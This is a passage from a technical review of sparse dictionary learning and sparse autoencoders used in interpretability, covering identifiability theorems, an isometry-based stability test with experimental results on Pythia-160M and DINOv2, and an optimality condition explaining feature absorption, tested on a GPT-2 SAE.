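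The required number of activations becomes polynomial in m if k stays fixed as m grows, or if the rival dictionary's codes also use few supports. If the rival could use only 4,096 supports, 159,745 activations on each original support would be enough, or about 654 million in total. That is a realistic amount of data, but an SAE's training loss doesn't limit how many supports the rival can use. The original codes would also have to repeat each exact set of 40 atoms about 160,000 times.

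Nobody can have obtained a positive result from the confirmation procedure on activations at this scale, because step 2 alone requires more tokens than any dataset could contain. Garfinkle and Hillar discuss a probabilistic version of the counting step. In their simulations with small collections of supports, it nearly always succeeded with a small fraction of the stated number of samples, but a small fraction of 10⁹⁸ can still be more than any dataset could contain.

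### Dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions

Much less data can be enough if m is at most n and the atoms are independent. In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2019) replace the C(m, k) small subspaces with m large ones, which they call hyperplanes, each spanned by all atoms but one. An activation with at most k active atoms lies in at least m − k hyperplanes, one for each zero in its code. Together, the m hyperplanes determine the atoms.

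Suppose that one hyperplane of D contains p activations, any m − 1 of which are independent. If the rival lacks this hyperplane, each of its m hyperplanes contains at most m − 2 of the p activations. But every activation lies in at least m − k of the rival's hyperplanes, so p(m − k) ≤ m(m − 2). The rival must therefore include every hyperplane of D that contains more than m(m − 2)/(m − k) such activations, and D is essentially unique if all m of its hyperplanes do.

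For m = 3 and k = 2, this means four points per hyperplane. Three aren't always enough. Cohen and Gillis give nine points, three on each hyperplane, that have exactly two decompositions, which refutes an earlier theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki. Such configurations have probability zero when the points are random, but a deterministic guarantee has to exclude them. Identifying the hyperplanes one after another lowers the requirement to four, three and two points, as long as the later points avoid the hyperplanes already identified.

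The total number of points needed grows like m³/(m − k)², which is proportional to m if a fixed share of each code is zero. With 768 atoms and 77 zeros in each code, the theorem requires 7,641 points on each hyperplane and at least 76,212 in total.

At k = 40, however, no data can satisfy the theorem's conditions. With m = 768, each hyperplane needs 809 points, any 767 of which must be linearly independent. For each of the hyperplane's 767 atoms, the points that don't use it lie in a 766-dimensional space, so there can be at most 766 of them. The codes can therefore have at most 767 × 766 = 587,522 zeros across these atoms, but 809 codes with 40 active atoms have at least 809 × 727 = 588,143. The sequential version also fails because it needs the same 809 points on its first hyperplane. The theorem is better suited to codes with a modest share of zeros than to very sparse ones.

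The usual alternative to a hard limit on k is to minimize the sum of absolute coefficients with atoms of bounded length. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, show that the generating dictionary may not be the global minimum of this objective, even for simple data. To avoid this problem, Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, minimize |det D|, the volume that the atoms span, while requiring the absolute values in each row of Z to sum to at most one.

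Suppose two activations have codes (½, ½) and (½, −½) in D. In the dictionary with atoms (d₁ + d₂)/2 and (d₁ − d₂)/2, their codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both fits satisfy the constraint, but the second dictionary has half the volume, so the criterion selects the sparser fit.

In general, a rival has codes WZ and dictionary DW⁻¹ for some invertible matrix W. We scale each row of Z so that its absolute values sum to one. Hu and Huang's condition on Z is that every vector w with ‖wᵀZ‖₁ ≤ 1 has length at most one, with equality only at the coordinate vectors and their negatives. Each row of W satisfies this inequality, so its length is at most one. The absolute value of W's determinant is at most the product of these lengths, so it is also at most one, and the rival can't have a smaller volume than D. If the volumes are equal, W only reorders the atoms and changes their signs. D has to be invertible,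 but its atoms can be as coherent as we like.

Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, although finding a single longer w proves that it fails. For random codes, Hu and Huang bound the probability of failure instead. If each coefficient is independently nonzero with probability q, and the nonzero values are Gaussian, that probability is at most

4 exp(m log m − Nq(1 − q)).

With m = 768 and an average of 40 active atoms, about 103,500 activations bring the random-code bound below one percent. Of the results in this section, this one holds up best when the scale changes, but it requires an exact factorization and at most 768 atoms. SAE latents are also nonnegative and unlikely to be independent, so the bound doesn't directly apply to them.

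### Attempts to extend the volume criterion

*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) states a similar result for overcomplete dictionaries, with a number of samples that grows like (m²/n) log(m²/n). If correct, this would make recovery feasible in the running example, but the condition on the codes is too strong to allow k = 40. Once the rows of Z are scaled as before, the set of all vectors Zθ, where every entry of θ is between −1 and 1, must contain both (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, −1, 0, …, 0). To produce the first vector, θ must match the signs of rows 1 and 2 wherever those rows are nonzero, so the rows must have equal signs wherever both are nonzero. The second vector requires opposite signs there, so no activation can use both atoms. The same holds for every pair of atoms, so each code can have only one active atom,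 and the paper's claim that random codes with several active atoms satisfy the condition can't be right.

In the accompanying experiment, Sun and Huang generated 200 samples from 20 atoms in 10 dimensions, with five active atoms in each code, and recovered the dictionary with a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸ over multiple runs. Hillar and Sommer's theorem for random coefficients would require 93,024 samples. The recovery suggests that uniqueness requires far less data than the theorems do, although it doesn't prove that no other dictionary fits.

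Counting unknowns gives a lower limit on the number of activations needed to determine the dictionary. Apart from scale, the dictionary in the running example has 4,096 × 767 free numbers. Each activation supplies 768 equations and introduces 40 unknown coefficients, which leaves 728 equations to constrain the dictionary. With fewer than 4,316 generic activations, a continuous family of dictionaries would fit exactly, even if we knew every support. A training set of 500 million tokens is far above this limit and far below 10⁹⁸, so these theorems don't settle whether it determines the dictionary.

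## An isometry test for trained sparse autoencoders

The recovery theorems above allow for every possible set of k atoms. Nelson and colleagues impose a condition only on supports that actually occur, and during training they estimate how close a dictionary comes to meeting it.

### A stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined

Nelson and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that codes can stay ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. Its proof constructs an example for any 2 ≤ k ≤ n and m ≥ k + 2. For k = 40, atoms 1 to 40 are the coordinate vectors e₁, …, e₄₀. Atoms 41 and 42 lie in the plane of e₃₉ and e₄₀, along (1, κ) and (κ, 1) for some κ between 0 and 1, and the remaining atoms lie anywhere in the span of the first 40. One encoder can write any reconstruction with atoms 1 to 40, and another can use atoms 41 and 42 in place of atoms 39 and 40. Both encoders are continuous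 and have the same error. Their supports differ wherever the reconstruction has a component in the plane of e₃₉ and e₄₀, so at least one of them also differs from the original encoder's support.

All 4,096 atoms in this dictionary lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, so it would reconstruct most real activations badly. The theorem doesn't show that training finds dictionaries like this one, although the paper's abstract presents the theorem as theoretical proof that SAEs are highly unstable.

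### Conditions on the supports that occur

Let S be the union of the supports of two independently drawn activations, which contains up to 80 atoms in the running example. The approximate RIP requires every eigenvalue of G = D_SᵀD_S to lie within δ of 1 with probability one, whereas the classical RIP requires this for every set of 80 atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar relaxed the spark condition in a similar way, but the isometry version includes a margin, which gives better control of errors. Because the approximate RIP is weaker than the classical one, its conclusion covers only inputs from the distribution that produced the supports.

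The theorem needs two more assumptions. One is sufficient richness, which means that, for each atom i, two activations can have supports that share i and nothing else. An atom for dogs that is never active without an atom for animals violates this. If one atom were active on every token, every pair of supports would share it, and no other atom could meet the condition. Sufficient richness is the easiest of the theorem's conditions to confirm, because it takes only one suitable pair of activations per atom. If supports were uniformly random, about 69 percent of the pairs that share a given atom would share no other.

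Sufficient diversity is an assumption about the coefficients. The original version required each support to have k codes that form a well-conditioned matrix. Nelson and colleagues found that this was too weak when they wrote the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from an OpenAI model. The proof needs k activations that share a support in the first SAE and also share one in the second. The revised version therefore requires the codes on each support to have a probability density bounded above zero on some region of positive volume in k dimensions. The second SAE divides this region among at most C(m, k) supports, so at least one support covers at least 1/C(m, k) of the volume. That part of the region contains k codes whose matrix has a smallest singular value of at least some ζ > 0.

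Nelson and colleagues regard failures of this assumption as pathological. But testing it would be hard, because every support would require at least 40 activations with exactly those 40 atoms active.

### The near-uniqueness theorem

Suppose that two SAEs meet these conditions and both reconstruct almost every activation to within a distance ε. Define

η = 2√k·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)), α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²), ρ = (1 + 2/α)η.

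If ρ ≤ √(1 − δ)/4, a single reordering of the atoms, with sign changes, brings every atom of one dictionary within 2ρ of its partner in the other. The same matching aligns the codes to within

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k·ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ),

where B is the greatest length of an activation. The first term is the error bound for a known dictionary, and the second is the cost of having learned it. With δ and ζ fixed, both bounds shrink in proportion to ε.

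The proof goes from subspaces to atoms, as Hillar and Sommer's does, but allows for error at each step. Take k activations that have support S in the first SAE, support T in the second, and well-spread codes. Each activation is within ε of both its reconstructions, so the first SAE's reconstructions lie within 2ε of the span of the atoms in T. These k reconstructions span the same subspace as the atoms in S, so every unit vector in that subspace is within η of the span of the atoms in T.

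Next, choose supports S₁ and S₂ that share only atom i, and let T₁ and T₂ be their partners in the second SAE. By the isometry condition, the spans of S₁ and S₂ meet only along dᵢ, and apart from that direction the angle between them has sine at least α. If T₁ and T₂ shared no atoms, the same bound would separate their spans, which is impossible because both pass close to dᵢ. If they shared two or more atoms, their spans would have a common direction perpendicular to dᵢ. The spans of S₁ and S₂ would then both pass close to that direction, which the angle bound rules out. So T₁ and T₂ share exactly one atom, and it lies close to dᵢ or −dᵢ.

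The isometry condition also keeps different atoms apart, so an atom's match doesn't depend on our choice of S₁ and S₂, and no two atoms have the same match. Once the atoms are matched, the difference between two aligned codes involves only atoms from a union of two observed supports. A small difference in reconstruction therefore implies a small difference in the codes.

Lean has checked the matching argument and the explicit bounds, but not the volume argument that gives ζ. The formal proof also showed that one of the original assumptions, that any two atoms can appear in disjoint supports, is unnecessary.

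Both SAEs have to satisfy the isometry condition, so a good result for one dictionary doesn't rule out a badly conditioned alternative that fits equally well. Garfinkle and Hillar's procedure, by contrast, covers every alternative of a given size. Nelson and colleagues also do not claim that SAEs meeting the condition recover the factors that generated the data.

### Estimating the isometry constant

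For a set S of unit-length atoms, the eigenvalues λ of G average exactly 1. Nelson and colleagues measure their mean squared deviation from 1,

(1/|S|) Σ(λ − 1)² = tr(G²)/|S| − 1.

The trace of G² is the sum of the squared entries of G, so this score equals (|S| − 1) times the mean squared cosine between different atoms in S. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the score is about 79/768, or 0.103.

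The score can be used as a training penalty without computing eigenvalues. If g is a vector of |S| independent standard Gaussian entries, the expected value of ‖Gg‖²/|S| is tr(G²)/|S|, which equals the score plus a constant, so one random draw per set gives an unbiased estimate of that sum. Nelson and colleagues add this penalty to the loss with a weight of 0.1.

The remaining problem is choosing S. The 512 million tokens in the Pythia experiment form about 10¹⁷ pairs, too many to test, so the test builds S from one activation at a time. Before sparsification, the encoder gives every atom a coefficient, and S consists of the 2k atoms with the largest absolute coefficients. The top k are the activation's own support, and the next k stand in for the support of a second activation. Because the encoder is nearly linear, the next k tend to point in directions similar to those of the active atoms,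 which makes them likely to reveal a badly conditioned pair.

### Why a low score is not a certificate

The score is an average, while δ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1. For example, if two of 80 atoms are identical and all other pairs are at right angles, the score is 2/80 = 0.025, lower than that of any model in the experiments. But one eigenvalue is zero, so δ = 1 and the theorem doesn't apply.

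A score of R guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − √(79R), which is positive only if R is below 0.0127. The lowest score on real activations was 0.114. If the sets are uniformly random, no dictionary of this size can have an average score below 0.0127, because the Welch bound keeps the average above 0.083. Computing the extreme eigenvalues of each sampled set and reporting the worst would come closer to what the theorem requires.

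Even the worst sampled set would be inconclusive. The runners-up need not be the support of any real activation, so the sampled sets can miss bad pairs that occur and include combinations that never occur. Sampling also can't rule out rare failures.

The reconstruction error is the largest obstacle. In the most favorable case, δ = 0, the theorem requires ε ≤ ζ/(24√k), which is ζ/152 for k = 40. For activations of unit length, ζ is at most 1 + ε, so ε must be below 0.0067 on almost every activation. The models' mean squared errors on real activations range from 0.148 to 0.237, or distances of 0.38 to 0.49, roughly 60 to 70 times the limit. The volume argument guarantees only a far smaller ζ, below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ in the running example, because it allows the second SAE to split each region among 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. If the second SAE uses only a few supports in each region, the true ζ could be much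 larger.

### Experiments on synthetic data

Nelson and colleagues compare four models at the size of the running example:

- TopK is the standard design.
- AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients that are largest in absolute value, so an atom can contribute with either sign.
- iSAE adds the isometry penalty to AbsTopK.
- iSAE-ME also replaces the single encoder pass with five steps, each of which revises the previous code.

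They train each model several times with different random seeds and match the atoms of two runs one to one by absolute cosine. The dictionary cosine is the average over matched atoms. Support overlap is again the share of active atoms common to both runs, and code error is the distance between aligned codes divided by the average code length. To separate the dictionary's contribution from the encoder's, they discard the encoders, recompute the codes by orthogonal matching pursuit, and measure the overlap again.

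The synthetic activations are noiseless combinations of 4,096 known atoms, either random or clustered directions. To make a code, Nelson and colleagues draw 4,096 Gaussian coefficients and keep the 40 largest in absolute value.

| Atoms | Model | Squared error | Isometry score | Dictionary cosine | Support overlap | Code error | Overlap with pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.172 |
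| Random | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 | 0.914 |
| Random | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.558 | 0.913 |
| Random | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.997 |
| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.840 | 0.250 |
| Clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.637 | 0.675 |
| Clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.706 |
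| Clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.877 |

TopK does poorly partly because the true coefficients in the data are negative half the time. A model with nonnegative latents would need two atoms to represent each true atom.

With random atoms, different AbsTopK runs learn nearly the same dictionary, but their encoders agree on only about 26 of 40 active atoms. Using matching pursuit on the same dictionaries raises the overlap to about 38, so the AbsTopK encoder causes most of the disagreement. The five-step encoder removes nearly all of the disagreement.

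On clustered atoms, the isometry score poorly predicts agreement. iSAE has the best score but an overlap of 0.497, while iSAE-ME has the worst score and an overlap of 0.873. The true atoms are themselves coherent, so a dictionary that recovers them must be coherent too, but the penalty discourages coherence.

### Experiments on real activations

For real data, Nelson and colleagues use layer 12 of Pythia-160M on text from the Pile and image patches from DINOv2 on ImageNet.

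| Activations | Model | Squared error | Isometry score | Dictionary cosine | Support overlap | Code error | Overlap with pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 |
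| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.305 |

On Pythia, allowing negative coefficients gives the largest gain, raising the number of shared active atoms from about 23 to 31 out of 40. Adding the isometry penalty then lowers that number to about 28 but improves the overlap with matching pursuit. On DINOv2, the penalty improves both measures.

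Agreement between dictionaries and agreement between codes can therefore move in opposite directions. On DINOv2, the penalty lowers the dictionary cosine from 0.862 to 0.846 but raises the support overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. On Pythia, iSAE-ME has slightly less support overlap than TopK but a much smaller code error, which suggests that its runs differ mostly in weakly active atoms. A researcher who lists the active concepts would still get a different list from each run.

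An independent test casts doubt on the gain in code agreement. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained iSAE and TopK on four language and vision models, with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. On average, iSAE had the higher dictionary cosine (0.77 against 0.73), but its matched coefficients had a correlation of only 0.43, against 0.69 for TopK. Part of this gap may come from sign flips, since iSAE's atoms can change sign between runs and the paper doesn't describe realigning them when measuring correlation. The ranking was reversed in a separate comparison on the vision model CLIP, with 0.588 for iSAE and 0.499 for TopK.

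The five-step encoder has a smaller reconstruction error, but it lowers agreement on both DINOv2 and Pythia, in dictionary cosine as well as support overlap. Nelson and colleagues consider optimization the main obstacle, but they suggest that the SAEs may also be too small to represent the activations well. Choi and colleagues show how much the training procedure can matter. When they only replaced the encoder with a separate optimization for each activation, the dictionary cosine between runs on Pythia-160M was 0.29. It rose to 0.84 when they also refitted the active coefficients without the sparsity penalty. Apart from any difference in how hard they are to optimize, synthetic data may suit the model better than real activations do, because the synthetic codes are exactly sparse, their supports are uniformly random, and every active coefficient is large.

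More agreement did not make the SAEs more useful in Nelson and colleagues' downstream tests on Pythia, which used the SAEBench benchmark suite. AbsTopK, the most consistent model, had the highest language-model loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation (4.004, against 3.974 for TopK). iSAE-ME, the least consistent by dictionary cosine and support overlap, had the lowest loss (3.906). All four SAEs detected known concepts with nearly the same accuracy (0.906 to 0.909). TopK was best at removing spurious correlations by zeroing latents (0.381, against 0.293 to 0.348 for the others), perhaps because zero more clearly means that a concept is absent when latents can't be negative.

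## What optimal sparse dictionaries must look like

SAE training minimizes a loss, but the dictionary with the lowest loss may not be the one that generated the data. Some theorems assume that sparse true features exist and establish whether the minimum recovers them. Others describe what any minimum must look like without assuming anything about how the data was generated, so researchers can apply them to a real network, whose true features nobody knows.

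### Recovery when features rarely co-occur

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE whose encoder and decoder share one matrix. The code is z = ReLU(Dᵀx) and the reconstruction is Dz, with no bias. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with no penalty on the coefficients. The activations are x = D\*z\*, where D\* contains the true atoms. The true coefficients are independent and identically distributed, each zero with probability S and positive otherwise.

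The recovery theorem requires at least as many latents as true features, no two true atoms with a positive dot product, and S approaching 1. Under these conditions, D\*, padded with unused atoms, minimizes the loss and returns the true codes. As S approaches 1, activations with several active features become negligible compared with those with one. If only feature j is active, with coefficient a, the encoder computes a·D\*ᵀdⱼ before the ReLU. For unit-length atoms, entry j is a and no other entry is positive. The ReLU therefore keeps only entry j, and the decoder returns a·dⱼ exactly.

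The running example is far from meeting these conditions. At most 2n nonzero vectors in n dimensions can have pairwise nonpositive dot products, so 768 dimensions allow at most 1,536 such atoms, and the example has 4,096. If its 4,096 features were active independently, with 40 active on average, the chance that an activation had at most one active feature would be about 10⁻¹⁶.

Cui and colleagues also state that D\* is the only minimizer, up to order, when there are exactly as many latents as features. They work this out for two perpendicular atoms and then wrongly extend the result to every D\*. If the true atoms are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), rotating all four by 45 degrees gives another dictionary with zero loss, however sparse the features are, because two perpendicular axes with an atom at each end reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. Each true feature then activates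 two latents, at 0.71 each. In the same way, 1,536 latents can reconstruct every 768-dimensional activation perfectly using any orthonormal basis. This loss doesn't penalize the coefficients. Such a penalty would favor the original atoms when features appear one at a time, because the coefficients would total 1 rather than 1.41.

They also state a theorem that D\* minimizes the loss at any sparsity if the overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Three unit atoms at 120 degrees are a counterexample. The SAE reconstructs a single active feature exactly, but d₁ + d₂ at only half its length. Lengthening all the atoms slightly reduces the loss by a first-order amount when features co-occur and increases it by only a second-order amount when they don't, so D\* isn't the minimum.

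Their examples of wrong codes are sounder. With atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and true code (0.5, 1, 0.8), the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature is the strongest in the true code but only the second strongest in the encoder's output. No encoder could avoid this, because the opposite atoms cancel and both codes give the same activation.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to have separate weights. They assume that feature directions have unit length, and that features are nonnegative and activate independently, each with probability at most 1/m. They approximate the loss by the part that comes from activations with exactly one active feature. The error of this approximation is at most m²(1 − S)²C, where C is the largest squared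 reconstruction error. The loss can never exceed C, so the bound is informative only when m(1 − S), the average number of active features, is below one. When the average is 40, the bound is 1,600C.

The approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature direction that appears alone. This doesn't require any latent to match a feature, and in the rotated square, none does. Tang and colleagues therefore conclude that some minima recover no true features.

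They also show how training can stall above the minimum loss. This can happen when two perpendicular features activate one latent, whose atom lies halfway between them, while a second latent is dead. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss, although using both latents would reduce it to zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, resetting dead latents during training led to a lower loss, which fits this explanation.

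SAEs can still recover the true features in settings the theorems don't cover. Tang and colleagues generated activations from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. TopK models recovered 87 to 100 percent of the features, depending on k, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, while ReLU models recovered none.

### A condition that every optimum meets

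Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumption about how the activations arose. The objective is the average over activations of

‖x − b − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁,

with nonnegative codes and unit-length atoms. (Nonnegative codes with unrestricted atoms make this a penalized semi-nonnegative factorization.) Each code is free to take its best value, without an encoder.

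Let zⱼ(t) be the coefficient of atom j on activation t, and z̄ⱼ its average over all N activations. The normalized coefficient zⱼ(t)/z̄ⱼ − 1 averages zero and equals −1 whenever atom j is off. Dorrell's condition applies to each atom i separately. The vector of negated cosines between atom i and the other atoms must lie in the convex hull of the vectors of the other atoms' normalized coefficients observed while atom i is off, so it must be a weighted average of those vectors.

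Dorrell derives this by perturbing the codes, but it also follows from three facts about the residuals e(t) = x(t) − b − Dz(t) at any local minimum:

- The residuals average zero, or a different bias would lower the loss.
- The product dᵢᵀe(t) equals λ when atom i is active and is at most λ when it is off, or changing the coefficient would help.
- The average of zⱼ(t)e(t) is λz̄ⱼdⱼ, or turning atom j would help.

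Give activation t the weight y(t) = (λ − dᵢᵀe(t))/(Nλ). By the second fact, these weights are never negative and are zero whenever atom i is active. By the first, they sum to one. The third then gives

Σ y(t)zⱼ(t) = z̄ⱼ(1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)).

Dividing by z̄ⱼ and subtracting one gives the condition. It requires a single set of weights on the activations without atom i that makes every other atom's average coefficient 1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) times its usual average.

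For two atoms with cosine c, this means 1 − c must lie between the smallest and largest values of z₂/z̄₂ among activations with atom 1 off, and likewise with the atoms swapped. Suppose each atom is independently active a tenth of the time, always with the same coefficient. With atom 1 off, z₂/z̄₂ is either 0 or 10. Since 1 − c is always between 0 and 2, the pair satisfies the condition at any angle. The lower limit matters if the atoms are never off together. For example, if z₂ is always at least 0.4 times its average while atom 1 is off, c can be at most 0.6. More closely aligned atoms explain much of the same data, so merging them lowers the loss. Correlated atoms can satisfy the condition, provided each sometimes has a large coefficient while the other is off.

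Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on data of all three kinds at various angles. The learned latents mixed the two sources only where the condition predicts mixing.

### Why hierarchies split

Suppose that one atom stands for dogs and another for Labradors, and that the Labrador atom is active only when the dog atom is. The Labrador coefficient is then zero whenever the dog atom is off, so the condition requires 1 − c = 0, which means the two atoms would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a feature that is active only when another feature is.

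If the atoms are perpendicular and each Labrador has a coefficient of one on both, the coefficients total two. When the Labrador atom is rotated toward the dog atom by an angle φ, the codes can still reconstruct every Labrador exactly, with coefficients of 1/cos φ on the Labrador atom and 1 − tan φ on the dog atom. Their total falls steadily until φ reaches 45 degrees, where the Labrador atom alone reconstructs each Labrador with a coefficient of 1.41. Other dogs still activate the dog atom.

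Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. In a case that Dorrell cites, a latent for words starting with S did not activate on the word "short", which had its own latent. In feature splitting, a latent for a broad concept in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as when a latent for base64 text became separate latents for its digits, letters and ASCII characters. Both changes turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which pass the test easily. If category j occurs with frequency qⱼ and some activations belong to no category, a dictionary with one atom per category passes exactly when, for every i, the sum of qⱼ(1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)) over the other categories is at most one. Perpendicular atoms always satisfy this.

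Tang and colleagues reach absorption by another route, proving that if an encoder can give each parent concept its own latent, it can also give one sub-concept a separate latent and leave the rest with the parent's. This shows that absorption is possible, while Dorrell's condition explains why a clean hierarchy of latents isn't stable. Whether real activations contain strict hierarchies is an empirical question, but the lack of hierarchical latents in an SAE is no evidence against such hierarchies, since the objective would remove those latents anyway.

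A similar condition limits what a dictionary can leave in its residuals. For example, if the dictionary has a dog atom but no Labrador atom, and the Labrador feature appears only with dogs, the dog atom must tilt toward the Labrador direction.

### Wider dictionaries divide the data into rays

Suppose an activation uses two different atoms, d₁ and d₂, with coefficients z₁ and z₂. The length of z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ is less than z₁ + z₂, so a single new atom pointing from the bias b to the reconstruction would give the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. With unlimited atoms, every code at the global minimum therefore has at most one active atom. Activations within λ of b get an empty code, and the dictionary needs one atom for each ray from b that contains an activation farther away than λ. As λ approaches zero, b approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to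 the data.

Splitting therefore stops only when every ray has an atom. If all 512 million tokens in the Pythia experiment lay on different rays and outside the λ-ball, that would take 512 million atoms. Each activation would then have its own atom, and the dictionary would no longer describe any activation as a combination of concepts. Under Dorrell's test, a narrower dictionary at a local optimum is already globally optimal if no residual is longer than λ.

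One-dimensional data have at most two rays. If more than half the values equal the minimum, the median does too, and one atom is enough. Otherwise the optimum uses two atoms pointing in opposite directions. This may explain the pairs of latents with opposite directions that researchers have found in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2. The latents in these pairs are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. The pairs disappear when latents can be negative.

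### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell tested a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with a coefficient penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On a 65,024-token sample of OpenWebText, the same size as each of the other test samples, about 3,700 atoms were active on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 percent gave 77 million pairs, again without a violation. Testing all the atoms jointly would be much harder, so Dorrell tested the 25 atoms closest to failing, each against up to 100 others, and all 25 passed.

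To see whether the test could fail at all, Dorrell applied the same SAE to the activations of other layers.

| Layer | Share of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Every violation was a strict hierarchy. Of the 22 violations at layer 6, 18 involved one atom that responds to tokens early in a passage. At that layer, it was active on all tokens at the first 40 positions, so other early-position atoms never appeared without it. At layer 8, it was active on 6 to 38 percent of the tokens at those positions.

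Changing the text had a similar effect. French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced violating pairs, but English Wikipedia did not. For example, an atom for foreign words in English text is active on so much of French Wikipedia that it is active everywhere an atom for words like "as" is active. In the joint test, 2 of the 25 atoms failed on mixed code and 3 on Python, but none failed on French or German.

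The test is not very sensitive. At layers 7 and 9 the unexplained variance was about twice its training value, yet no pair failed. Layer 4 had 146 violations, which is few compared with the 14 million pairs tested at layer 8. One reason is that a single token with the child active and the parent off can be enough for a pair to pass. The test allows any weights on the tokens, but at a real optimum the residuals determine them. Suppose that the atoms are perpendicular, the child is active on 0.5 percent of tokens with a constant coefficient, and one token in 65,024 is the only exception to the hierarchy. That token would need a weight of 0.005, which requires a residual of about −324λ along the parent atom. With λ near 2.3, this is about −750, but the SAE's residuals have a standard deviation of only about 3 in the direction where they vary most. Computing the weights from the residuals would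 make the test much stricter.

Passing even a strict test would only show that a dictionary could be an optimum, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Several dictionaries can meet it on the same data. For example, SAEs of five widths, from 768 to 24,576 latents, passed Dorrell's residual test on OpenWebText.

An optimal dictionary can also differ from the one that generated the data. For the three points (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) from the first section, the geometric median is (2, 2). With small λ and enough atoms, the best dictionary therefore has one atom along (1, −1) and another along (−1, 1). This dictionary passes every test of this kind because it is the global optimum, but it contains no atom from either D or D′, the two dictionaries that might have generated the points.

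### The encoder gap

Dorrell's results describe ideal codes, which a standard SAE can't always compute. For a fixed dictionary, the ideal code satisfies

zⱼ = ReLU(dⱼᵀ(x − b) − λ − Σ cos(dⱼ, dᵢ)zᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other atoms. The sum corrects for what those atoms already explain, so finding the code generally takes several rounds of adjustment. A one-layer encoder makes a single pass, without that correction. The two agree if the atoms are perpendicular, but at most 768 atoms can be perpendicular in the running example.

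In an example from Cui and colleagues, the encoder misses the true code partly because the code is ambiguous and partly through its own error. The three atoms are at 120 degrees, the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). The atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the activation unchanged and gives the nonnegative code with the smallest total, (0.4, 0.2, 0). No encoder could recover the 0.3 that was subtracted. But the second feature's remaining 0.2 is recoverable, and repeating the correction with b and λ set to zero converges to it. Separate encoder weights wouldn't fix the error for every activation in the plane, because the correct value of the first latent is one linear function of the activation between atoms 1 and 2 and a different one between atoms 1 and 3.

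The gap helps explain why Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder succeeded on random synthetic atoms. It also limits what Dorrell's condition implies for a trained SAE. The encoder can't adjust one token's coefficient without affecting other tokens, so dᵢᵀe(t) need not equal λ wherever atom i is active. In the GPT-2 SAE, the median of this product over each atom's active tokens was typically 2.38, close to the λ of 2.32 used in training. The product is therefore close to λ for the typical token, but it could still be far from λ for some tokens.

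## Nonnegative factorization: separability and sufficiently scattered data

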